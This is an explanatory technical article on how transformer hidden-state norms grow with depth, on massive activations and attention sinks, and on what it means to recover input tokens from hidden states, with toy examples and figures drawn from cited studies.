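# How transformer hidden states change with depth, and how that affects recovering tokens from them

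## Hidden states, distances and what it means to invert a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and changes that vector in a series of steps called layers. It uses the last version of the vector to predict the next token. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, because a user normally sees only text.

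Hidden states can still leak. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) write that an outsider could obtain them through leaked caches, shared computing pipelines or programming interfaces that expose intermediate results. They argue that anyone who stores hidden states is in effect storing the user's text. How far that holds depends on how well someone can recover the tokens from a state, which varies with the layer and with what "recover" means. The literature does not define this carefully enough.

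### From tokens to hidden states

The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for each vocabulary item. The token's row is its embedding. In the GPT model that the blog post *interpreting GPT* describes, each row has 1,600 coordinates. The model modifies this vector many times, then converts it into 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary item. The number of coordinates, $d$, is the same at every layer, so the same measurements make sense at every depth.

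A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer mixes in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In models such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, attention draws only on the current position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at position five depends only on tokens one to five.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one layer as

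$$\hat h = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \hat h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h)).$$

Both halves of a layer have the form $h_{\text{next}} = h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, where $F$ is the sublayer. The residual stream at a position is the sum of the embedding and every update so far. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream after a layer has added both its updates.

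In this design, called pre-norm, the model normalises the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself. It normalises the stream once, after the last layer, and then multiplies it by a matrix of output weights to get the scores. Some model families differ. For example, Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

The usual choice of Norm in recent models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define as

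$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

The $g_i$ are gains learned in training. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ by the same number, so the output doesn't change. With all gains at 1, the output always has length $\sqrt d$. With learned gains, it lies on an ellipsoid that depends only on the gains, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the state that points along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), a connection that Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Under either scheme, the sublayer's input doesn't depend on the state's length,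 except through a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

### Three candidates in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has $d = 2$ and a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c. Someone knows how a text begins (the prefix) and wants to find the next token. Appending each candidate to the prefix and running the model up to some layer gives the hidden states (3, 4) for a, (4, 3) for b and (0, 5) for c.

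Their size is the norm, the ordinary Euclidean length $\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. All three have norm 5.

Researchers measure the spread of a cloud of states in several ways, which do not always agree. One is the average pairwise distance, which is 3.02 for a, b and c. Cosine similarity, $x\cdot y / (\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert)$, compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The toy pairs have similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. A high average similarity among the states of unrelated tokens is called anisotropy. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies substantially. One common formula takes the variances $\lambda_i$ along the cloud's principal axes and computes $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which equals $d$ if the variance is the same in every direction and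 1 if the states all lie on a line. For a, b and c it gives 1.02, so the three points lie almost on a line even though they have two coordinates each.

For the recovery of tokens the neighbourhood matters most: which states lie nearest to a given one, and by what margin. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a layer and a prefix $\pi$ and take the smallest distance between any two candidates,

$$\Delta = \min_{v\neq v'} \lVert h(\pi\oplus v) - h(\pi\oplus v')\rVert,$$

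where $\pi\oplus v$ is the prefix with token $v$ appended. This is the gap. In the example it is 1.41, the distance from a to b. Dividing it by the typical norm at that layer gives the relative gap, here 0.28.

Suppose the observer obtains the hidden state of the true token. Matching means running the candidates through the model and choosing the one whose state is closest to the observed one. The right candidate would be at distance zero in exact arithmetic, but in practice two computations of the same state differ slightly because of rounding, different hardware or a different order of operations. This numerical noise shifts the observed point. If the true token is a and the noise is (0.3, −0.2), the observer sees (3.3, 3.8), which is 0.36 from a and 1.06 from b, so matching succeeds. If the noise is (0.6, −0.6), the observer sees (3.6, 3.4), which is 0.85 from a but only 0.57 from b, so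 matching picks the wrong token.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that noise shorter than half the gap can never do this. By the triangle inequality, if the observed point is less than $\Delta/2$ from the true state, it is more than $\Delta/2$ from every other candidate, so the true state is still the nearest. This bound is for the worst case, and longer noise can also be harmless. The same noise in the opposite direction, (−0.6, 0.6), would move the observed state away from b and cause no error. If the true token were c, whose nearest other candidate is 3.16 away, any noise shorter than 1.58 would be safe, which is more than twice $\Delta/2$.

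Multiply all three states by 20, as if the same arrangement turned up at a deeper layer where the residual stream is longer.

| Quantity | Original states | States × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 5 | 100 |
| Average pairwise distance | 3.02 | 60.3 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 28.3 |
| Relative gap | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the noise stays the same, matching becomes trivial, because an error of length 0.85 is far smaller than half the gap, 14.1. If the noise grows in proportion to the states, matching is exactly as hard as before. The earlier error of (0.6, −0.6) becomes (12, −12), the observed state is (72, 68), and the nearest candidate is again b.

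Which case applies depends on where the noise comes from. Rounding mostly falls under the second case, because floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers are 1/32 apart near 4 and 1/2 apart near 80. Noise added deliberately at a fixed strength falls under the first case. So a larger absolute gap at a deeper layer is not by itself evidence that the layer is easier to invert. This has some practical importance because Csordás and colleagues expect norms to grow with depth in any pre-norm model, since every sublayer adds to the residual stream.

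The next sublayer computes the same update in both columns, because RMSNorm with gains of 1 maps both (3, 4) and (60, 80) to (0.85, 1.13). That update can change the direction of (60, 80) far less than that of (3, 4), because (60, 80) is 20 times as long.

### Four meanings of "invertible"

Authors use the word for at least four properties, and a layer can have one of them without the others.

The first is injectivity, which means that no two inputs lead to the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a standard GPT-type transformer has this property for almost all parameter settings, even though RMSNorm sends (3, 4) and (60, 80) to the same point. Badger (2026) explains in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that a transformer is not invertible as a function of arbitrary vectors, since several of its components map many inputs to one output. But invertibility over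 a finite set of actual texts requires only as many distinct outputs as inputs. That is almost guaranteed in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where the many-to-one components rarely merge two of the finitely many starting points that tokens supply.

Injectivity sets no minimum distance between states. A gap of $10^{-30}$ satisfies it, though no computer in ordinary use would resolve a gap that small. Inverting a layer therefore has a second, stricter meaning, which requires the gap to exceed the noise by enough for matching to work. Whether a layer meets this requirement depends on the model, the number format and how closely the observer's hardware reproduces the original computation.

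In the third sense, a layer is invertible if a search can find the input with an acceptable amount of computing. Badger sets the limit at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor (or 24 on the newer H100) to find a working inverse, but concedes that feasibility is subjective. A different limit could change whether the same layer counts as invertible.

Lastly, a simple classifier may be able to identify the token from the state. The standard example is a linear probe, which multiplies the state by one trained matrix and picks the token with the highest score. A probe does not use the language model or the prefix, so it has to apply the same rule to states from every context. In the toy example, a second prefix might put a at (4.01, 3), b at (3.01, 4) and c at (0.01, 5). All six states are still distinct, and the closest two after either prefix are about 1.4 apart, so matching works as well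 as before. But a and b have nearly swapped positions, so no straight line separates the two states for a from the two for b, and a linear probe must fail. Even a more flexible classifier would have to distinguish points 0.01 apart. A context-dependent layer can therefore be easy to invert with the model and the prefix, but nearly impossible to decode with a probe.

Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing these meanings. Badger trained decoders to rebuild a text from the last token's state alone, got only about 5% of the tokens right for next-token predictors, and concluded that such states contain little information about the input. Nikolaou and colleagues say that missing information is not the cause when a probe or an inversion method fails. Badger's low accuracy is compatible with that claim, because it measures what a decoder could learn to extract with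 limited resources, which is a poor guide to what the state determines in principle. The injectivity theorem also gives no reason to expect that a decoder with limited resources will succeed.

### What the observer has, and what the observer wants

For each of these four, an observer may have the hidden states at all positions or at only one, and may want to recover the current token or the whole text up to it.

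An observer who has the states at every position can recover the tokens from left to right. The first state depends only on the first token, so the observer compares it with the state each candidate token would produce and keeps the match. The observer then appends each candidate for the second token to that prefix, compares again, and repeats this for each later position. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$, this takes at most $T\,|\mathcal V|$ trials, or about a million for 20 tokens with GPT-2. If one token is wrong, every later candidate has the wrong prefix, which makes the later matches unreliable. The guarantee of Nikolaou and colleagues therefore requires the noise to stay below half the gap at each position.

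When only the last token's hidden state is available, the earlier tokens are unknown, so a brute-force search has to try whole texts. For a text of 20 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues consider exact recovery from that one vector possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work.

How easy a layer is to invert depends on which tokens are being recovered. Before the first layer, the vector at a position is the token's row in the embedding table (plus, in GPT-2, a vector for its position). The current token is easiest to recover at this stage, since a lookup is enough. Earlier tokens can't be recovered from this vector at all, because attention hasn't yet mixed in any information about them. Once it does, the current token becomes harder to identify with a method that ignores the context.

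### Two traps in the software

Most experiments on open models get hidden states through Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to the library's reference page, *Model outputs*, the list of hidden states holds the output of the embedding as well as one entry per layer. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 12 layers and returns 13 states, as described in a user's forum question, *Last layer hidden state*. The entry at index 0 is the embedding. Other code numbers the layers from 0, so "layer 0" is the first attention and MLP pair. Mixing up the two conventions is harmless in the middle of a deep network, but at the start it confuses a vector that has no context with one that has some.

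The same user asked whether the thirteenth state comes before or after GPT-2's final LayerNorm. Hugging Face warns that some models normalise the last state before returning it, and that the last entry of the list may differ from the separate output for the final state. In the scaled example, normalisation would reduce a norm of 100 to 1.41, and a plot of norm against depth would show a collapse at the last layer that did not happen in the residual stream. For a plain pre-norm model, if multiplying the returned state by the output weights reproduces the model's scores, the final normalisation has already been applied. MAX, a library from Modular, avoids the ambiguity by offering states before and after the final norm as separate options.

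Interpretability tools can alter the states in subtler ways. By default, the older interface of TransformerLens, a library for inspecting a model's internal computations, folds the LayerNorm parameters into neighbouring weights and centres the weights, whereas version 3.0 keeps the original weights. These changes alter the intermediate vectors but not the next-token probabilities, so norms and distances from the two versions are not comparable. A reply in another forum thread, *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, recommends that authors state exactly where they extracted the hidden states, since the term can refer to the residual stream, the output of a sublayer or the output of the final norm.

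## How the size of hidden states grows with depth

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. This affects token recovery because rounding errors grow with it and the token's own embedding becomes a smaller part of the whole. Experiments on norm growth don't test token recovery, but they are relevant to the second meaning of "invertible", in which the gap has to exceed the numerical noise.

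### The GPT-2 XL measurement

In 2023 two researchers measured how hidden states grow in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per hidden state. They had GPT-4 write dozens of strings resembling GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm of the hidden state at every layer and position. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew at a nearly constant rate of about 4.5% per layer. It was roughly 30 near the start of the model and over 200 near the end.

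At 4.5% growth per layer, 48 layers multiply the norm by $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$. If no layer strengthened or erased the embedding, it would keep its original length, about 12% of the final norm. If the rest of the final state were also perpendicular to the embedding, the final state would point 83° away from it. For GPT-2 XL, 12% is probably too high, because the norm grew much faster than 4.5% per layer at the start.

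Suppose two candidate tokens follow the same prefix and every layer adds the same update to both hidden states. The gap between the states then stays the same as at the embedding, but shrinks 8.3-fold relative to their norm. With 1,600 coordinates, the typical size of a coordinate is 0.75 at a norm of 30 and 5 at a norm of 200. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart near 0.75 but 1/32 apart near 5, so rounding is eight times as coarse for the same gap. Real layers add different updates for different tokens, which can widen or narrow the gap, so norm growth alone doesn't determine how hard a deep layer is to invert.

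The researchers left the first position out of their averages. Their software puts an end-of-text token there, and its norm shot up in the early layers, stayed on a plateau and fell near the end. The states at this position depend on that token alone, so they are the same for every prompt. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) gives figures for the same effect in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers and starts each text with a special token of its own:

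| After layer | Norm at the first position |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.13 |
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 6 | 593.7 |
| 12 | 593.3 |
| 16 | 594.7 |
| 21 | 594.6 |
| 28 | 248.0 |

The norms at the first position were identical across eight prompts. In the middle of the network they are about 14 times the typical norm at later positions, which is therefore about 42. A few outlier coordinates account for most of the extra length. In a 20-token prompt, including the first position would raise the average norm from 42 to 70. If ordinary embeddings in this model are about as long as the special token's, an embedding carried forward unchanged would make up less than 3% of an ordinary token's norm by mid-depth, a much smaller share than in GPT-2 XL.

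The same two researchers also looked at other models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the standard deviation of the coordinates rose from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last. That is an average increase of 21% per layer over 11 steps, and the rate increased with depth. Most other models, including the larger GPT-2s and Meta's OPT, had long stretches of steady exponential growth, but in some of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models the norms fell in the later layers.

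### Two growth laws

If a layer adds an update $u$ to a state $h$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the new length follows from

$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\theta + \lVert u\rVert^2.$$

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, consider independent updates of length 1. When the updates point in independent random directions, the middle term is zero on average, so only the squares add up. After $L$ updates the expected squared norm is $L$, and the norm is about $\sqrt L$. This should describe an untrained model fairly well. Csordás and colleagues point out that at initialisation every sublayer's output has the same expected norm, because each receives a normalised input.

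The other law applies when updates keep pace with the stream. If each update has length $r\lVert h\rVert$ for some fixed $r$, and the angle also stays fixed, every layer multiplies the norm by the same factor,

$$g = \sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2},$$

and after $L$ layers the norm has grown by $g^L$. If the update points exactly along the state, $g$ is simply $1+r$. Alignment isn't necessary for exponential growth, though it makes growth much cheaper: a factor of 1.045 takes an update of 4.5% of the norm if it is aligned, but 30% if it is perpendicular. In GPT-2 XL, uncorrelated updates of the measured sizes would have produced far less growth than the researchers saw, so the real updates must have pointed partly along the existing state.

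The two laws give these values for a stream that starts at norm 1. The middle column assumes one perpendicular update of length 1 per layer.

| After layer | Equal, independent updates | Growth of 4.5% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 36 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 48 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

The two laws give similar totals, so it is hard to tell which one a model follows by comparing only its first and last layers. The shape of the curve is more informative, because over the last 12 layers the norm rises by 15% under the first law and by 70% under the second.

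*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* considers pre-norm models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It proves that the mean absolute coordinate after $D$ layers is at most a constant times $(1+C)^D$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the penalty. Because this is only an upper bound, a model whose norm grew with the square root of depth, or didn't grow at all, would also satisfy it. In the paper's own GPT-2 XL, trained with a tuned penalty, the growth stayed below the bound. The analysis gives no finite bound for pre-norm models trained without weight decay.

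### Where the larger updates come from

Under pre-norm, a sublayer's update doesn't depend on the length of the state. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes from this that a coordinate can become very large without changing the next layer's computation much. But the state's length matters when the model adds the update back. An update $u$ perpendicular to the state $h$ turns it by an angle whose tangent is $\lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$, so a 10° turn takes an update of length 5.3 when the state has length 30, but 35 when the state has length 200.

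Franke and colleagues also note that, under their square-root law, a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt L$ to overwrite the state left by $L$ updates of length 1. But if every layer's output is proportional to the stream, the square-root law no longer holds. If each update is perpendicular to the state and turns it by the same angle, $r$ is constant and the norm grows exponentially. For the norm to grow by 4.5% per layer, the angle would be 17°.

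Something other than the stream's length must therefore make the later outputs larger. The two researchers who studied GPT-2 XL considered two explanations. Later layers might have larger weights, or the states might carry some property that survives normalisation, such as the number of features present, and that makes outputs larger as it increases.

To separate the two, they fed each layer's MLP random vectors, normalised in the same way at every layer. These inputs carry no information about depth, so any growth in the outputs has to come from the weights. The outputs grew at the expected 4.5% per layer, but only between layers 30 and 43. For attention, they compared the weights directly. Each layer has 25 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. The size of the matrices that determine what a head writes into the stream rose at about the same rate as the actual attention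 output.

This favours the first possibility, but the match is only approximate. Random inputs produced larger MLP outputs than real states did, partly because they activated about four times as many neurons, and a similar estimate for attention was five times too large. The individual MLP weight matrices didn't grow at the expected rate either. The share of active neurons did grow exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, even for random inputs. The researchers concluded that a large part of the growth comes from the weights, but said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

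Their software had also folded the learned gains of each LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights, so they could not tell the two apart. Later work points to the gains, which training code often exempts from the weight decay that penalizes large matrices. Franke and colleagues suspect for this reason that the gains produce most of the large outputs. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains in 16 trained models from 9 families and found that they grow with depth, most clearly in the norm before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow the same nearly steady upward path. Larger gains only produce larger outputs if the matrices that follow them don't shrink to compensate. The folded measurement for GPT-2 XL covers the product of gains and matrices, and it suggests that the matrices don't compensate. For the other models, the gains alone don't show whether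 the matrices do.

Srivastava and Kanan interpret the pattern as a code by which the network represents the layer number. Their measurements of trained models don't establish this, because gains would also rise with depth if later layers simply needed larger outputs to have an effect. Their training experiments are more informative about whether growth is a defect. They built a model that sets the gains by an explicit function of depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, its residual stream had 4 to 100 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model's, but it still reached a lower loss.

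### Why a model would let the norm grow

The 2023 researchers tentatively suggested that the norm grows because it is easier for a layer to outweigh old content than to delete it. To delete a vector $v$ from the stream, a layer has to write exactly $-v$, which is difficult without information about the stream's scale. It is easier to write new content with a 4.5% larger norm. Commenters objected that the evidence showed how the norm grows but not why, and the researchers agreed that their explanation was only a guess. One commenter proposed that a larger norm gives layers a wider choice of nearly perpendicular directions. If so, the norm should grow faster in a model with more attention heads of fewer dimensions each, although changing the number of heads would also change how well the model predicts text.

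The claim that deletion is hard has not held up well. The falling norms in some Pythia and GPT-Neo models counted against it, since a norm can only fall if layers write against the existing content. The researchers suggested that these models might have learned to predict the scale. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) gives some support to this idea. It found that in models from six families, including Llama and Gemma, the norms of different states cluster tightly around a common value. If nearly every state at a layer has about the same length, the weights can have that length built in, and the layer can cancel old content without measuring each state's length.

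### How much each layer changes the state in newer models

Csordás and colleagues looked for such cancellation directly. They ran ten school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and compared the length and direction of each layer's total update with those of the state it was added to. A negative cosine similarity means the update partly erases the state, and a positive one means the update reinforces it. After the first few layers, updates in the first half of the model mostly erased part of the state. The sign flipped abruptly around the middle, and updates in the second half mostly reinforced the state.

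The size of the updates relative to the state was fairly constant through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply at about the same depth, near the middle. The drop was largest for attention, and the relative size rose again only in the last few layers. The state's norm grew quickly throughout. The state can grow even while updates erase features from it, because by the formula above, an update with cosine similarity $-0.1$ still lengthens the state if the update's norm is more than 20% of the state's. The team also cautions that an update can erase old features and write new ones at the same time, and that the cosine doesn't reflect the new ones.

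Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same drop at mid-depth. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models varied more. In the 14B model, the later layers kept contributing at a steadier rate, and in the 32B model, the early layers mattered less than the late ones. So the drop seems to be common to the Llama 3.1 models but not to pre-norm models in general.

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The state's coordinates grew over the layers, and the speed at which the state changed increased most steeply in the final third. This is compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the second half of the layers changes the state less, because they divided the distance a state moves by the state's length, while Fernando and Guitchounts measured the distance itself. When a state is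 long, a large step can change its direction only slightly, and Fernando and Guitchounts also found that successive states become more similar in direction with depth.

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer turns the hidden state, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the state by almost 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers between them turned it by similar small angles, which the team's idealised version of this pattern sets at 0.45 radians, or 26°. The states of the other 0.4% hardly turned in the middle layers, and the tokens the team checked from this group were the first in their documents. The norm also changed a lot at both ends of the network and little in between.

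Together, these findings imply that the layers erase a good deal of what is already in the state. If the 22 middle layers each turned the state by 26° with a perpendicular update, the norm would grow tenfold. For the state to turn that far and keep its length, the update's cosine similarity with it must be about $-0.22$. The jump at the last layer is less reliable, because Liu and colleagues took their states from Hugging Face's list of hidden states, whose last entry may already be normalised. Normalisation can change a state's direction as well as its length.

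They also compared models of different depths and found that the average turn per middle layer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Norm growth may behave similarly. The smallest GPT-2 has a quarter as many layers as GPT-2 XL, and its logarithmic growth rate is about 4.3 times as high. Two models are too few to establish the pattern, but the comparison is a reason not to apply the 4.5% figure to networks of other depths.

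Absolute norms are even harder to carry over from one model to another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports the mean norm at five layers, all before the final ones, in three model families. The norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Despite growing fastest, Llama had the smallest norms at all five layers, where those of GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times larger. A gap of 1 could therefore be wide in one model and narrow in another, so the relative gap is safer for comparing families. None of these layer-by-layer measurements includes Gemma 2, whose output normalisation changes how large an update can be.

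## Massive activations and the compressed middle layers

In Llama 3.2 3B, the first position's hidden state has an unusually large norm because of a few outlier coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activation" for such a coordinate, defining it as one whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer.

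Like norm growth, massive activations affect the second meaning of "invertible", matching under noise, because one huge coordinate can dominate both the distance between two states and the rounding error in that distance. They also explain much of the apparent collapse of hidden states into a few dimensions in the middle layers, a well-known finding that seems relevant to token recovery.

### Where they occur and how large they are

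Sun, Chen and colleagues fed several models short sentences and recorded the largest coordinates at a middle layer. They then used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens to find which layers and positions have outliers.

| Model | Layers | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
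| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations are rare. In Llama 2 7B, they made up at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a short prompt's hidden states. Their values exceed 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token.

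Massive activations also vary little from text to text. Over the 100 sequences, the largest value in Llama 2 13B averaged 1,278 in size with a standard deviation of 15. In the 7B model it averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Earlier work on compressing models described "outlier features", coordinates that are moderately large at many positions. Llama 2 7B has 10 of those and the 13B model has 25, but none of them has massive activations.

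The positions of massive activations can depend on whether the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special token that many models put before the first word. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral 7B without a BOS token had its massive activations at the first full stop, not at the first position. Adding a BOS token moved them from the full stop to the BOS token. Llama 2 has them at the first position, whichever token is there. A BOS token is convenient for an observer who wants to recover the text, because the position with the most unusual hidden state then holds a token the observer already knows.

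### How a layer writes the outlier and another removes it

Hidden-state norms in GPT-2 XL grow by a few per cent per layer, but massive activations appear suddenly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations to individual sublayers by comparing each sublayer's output with the residual stream.

| Model | Layers | Outlier written by | Outlier removed by |
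|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | MLP of layer 4 | MLP of layer 39, attention of layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |

In Llama 3 8B, the MLP in layer 32, the last layer, removes the outlier, so it is still present after layer 31.

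An MLP can produce such a jump because of its multiplicative design. In Llama models, it multiplies the normalised state $\tilde h$ by two different matrices, passes one result through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and applies a third matrix. At the positions that acquire outliers, SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. The output is then a product of two linear functions of the same state, so it is quadratic. For an outlier coordinate $k$, a single direction $s$ dominates this quadratic function, and the update is approximately

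$$u_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ has length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between the state and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant fixed by the weights. A state with a cosine of 0.9 to $s$ gets 81 times the update of a state with a cosine of 0.1. Only a few tokens point far enough in that direction to set off the jump.

The outlier coordinates share nearly the same $s$ and differ only in $\lambda_k$, so they should jump together in fixed proportion. The values for Llama 2 7B agree with this. The two largest have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two, 802 and 477, have a ratio of 1.68, as expected if each pair belongs to one of the two affected positions.

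After the jump, the residual stream carries the outlier values forward. Later sublayers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates. Near the end, one or more sublayers write almost the same values with the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to an ordinary size. Researchers who studied GPT-2 XL thought that deleting values this way would be difficult, but it is probably feasible here because the outliers hardly vary between texts, so the weights can store their values.

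*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the outliers to one layer and attributes them to that layer's normalisation and weights. It reports that their direction stays stable in later layers.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights always sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, trained models put most of the weight on a token with little content, usually the first. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

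Massive activations make that token easy for attention heads to find. They almost entirely determine the divisor in RMSNorm. In a state of 4,096 coordinates with outliers of 2,622 and 1,547, the divisor is about 48, so the outliers become 55 and 33, and a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. The sublayer therefore receives nearly the same vector, with two large entries, whatever the token was. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the positions with these outliers from layer 3 onwards, just after the outliers appear. The heads copy nearly the same vector from those positions to every token in the text, so it works like a constant added to the attention output.

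Llama 2 7B depends on these outliers, but not on the small variations in them. Setting the four values to zero, only in the layer where they first appear, made the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) infinite and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary coordinates had no effect.

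They also trained a GPT-2 whose attention heads each had an extra learned key and value, which gave the heads a place to put surplus attention weight. It developed no massive activations and predicted text equally well. A version in which the extra key and value were both zero still developed them. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT OSS models, which give each head a learned place for surplus weight but no learned value, also have large BOS activations. Preventing massive activations therefore seems to require both a place for the surplus weight and a learned constant to read from it.

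Massive activations and sinks don't have to occur together, though. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, and the sinks remained. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. They think the two usually occur together as a by-product of the pre-norm design.

### How massive activations form in training

The affected coordinates have no special role in the architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares three training runs of Pythia 410M (24 layers) that differ only in their random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A list of outlier coordinates from one model therefore can't be used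 for another unless the two share an origin. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B both have an outlier at coordinate 2070, and Sun, Chen and colleagues inferred from this that Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights.

The size of the outliers depends strongly on weight decay. The study trained an 8-layer model with 51 million parameters, then continued training from a point near the peak. Without weight decay, the median size of the coordinates kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. Across runs, the peak of the largest coordinate was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. At the normal decay setting, the weights that produce the outlier kept growing while the outlier declined, so shrinking weights do not explain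 the decline. The study did not establish why the same weights produced a smaller outlier.

Longer training also concentrates the sink token's hidden state in fewer coordinates. In Pythia 410M, the top three accounted for 55% of its squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training, so the norm of the remaining coordinates fell from 67% of the total norm to 10%. Any information about which token was at that position must be in those remaining coordinates or in small variations of the top three. The top three partly compensate for one another, since removing one at step 16,000 reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. The experiments that disturbed coordinates during training used only the 51-million-parameter model, in which the largest coordinates are not yet much larger than the rest, so their results may not apply to fully trained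 models.

### The entropy valley

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how many directions the hidden states of a prompt occupy. They put the states of all positions into a matrix with one row per position, and computed the share $p_j$ of the total squared length that lies along each principal direction. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j.$$

$H$ is 4 bits if the states spread evenly over 16 directions and 0 if they all lie along one line through the origin, so $2^H$ works as an effective number of directions. Unlike the effective dimension based on variances, this measure doesn't subtract the average state first.

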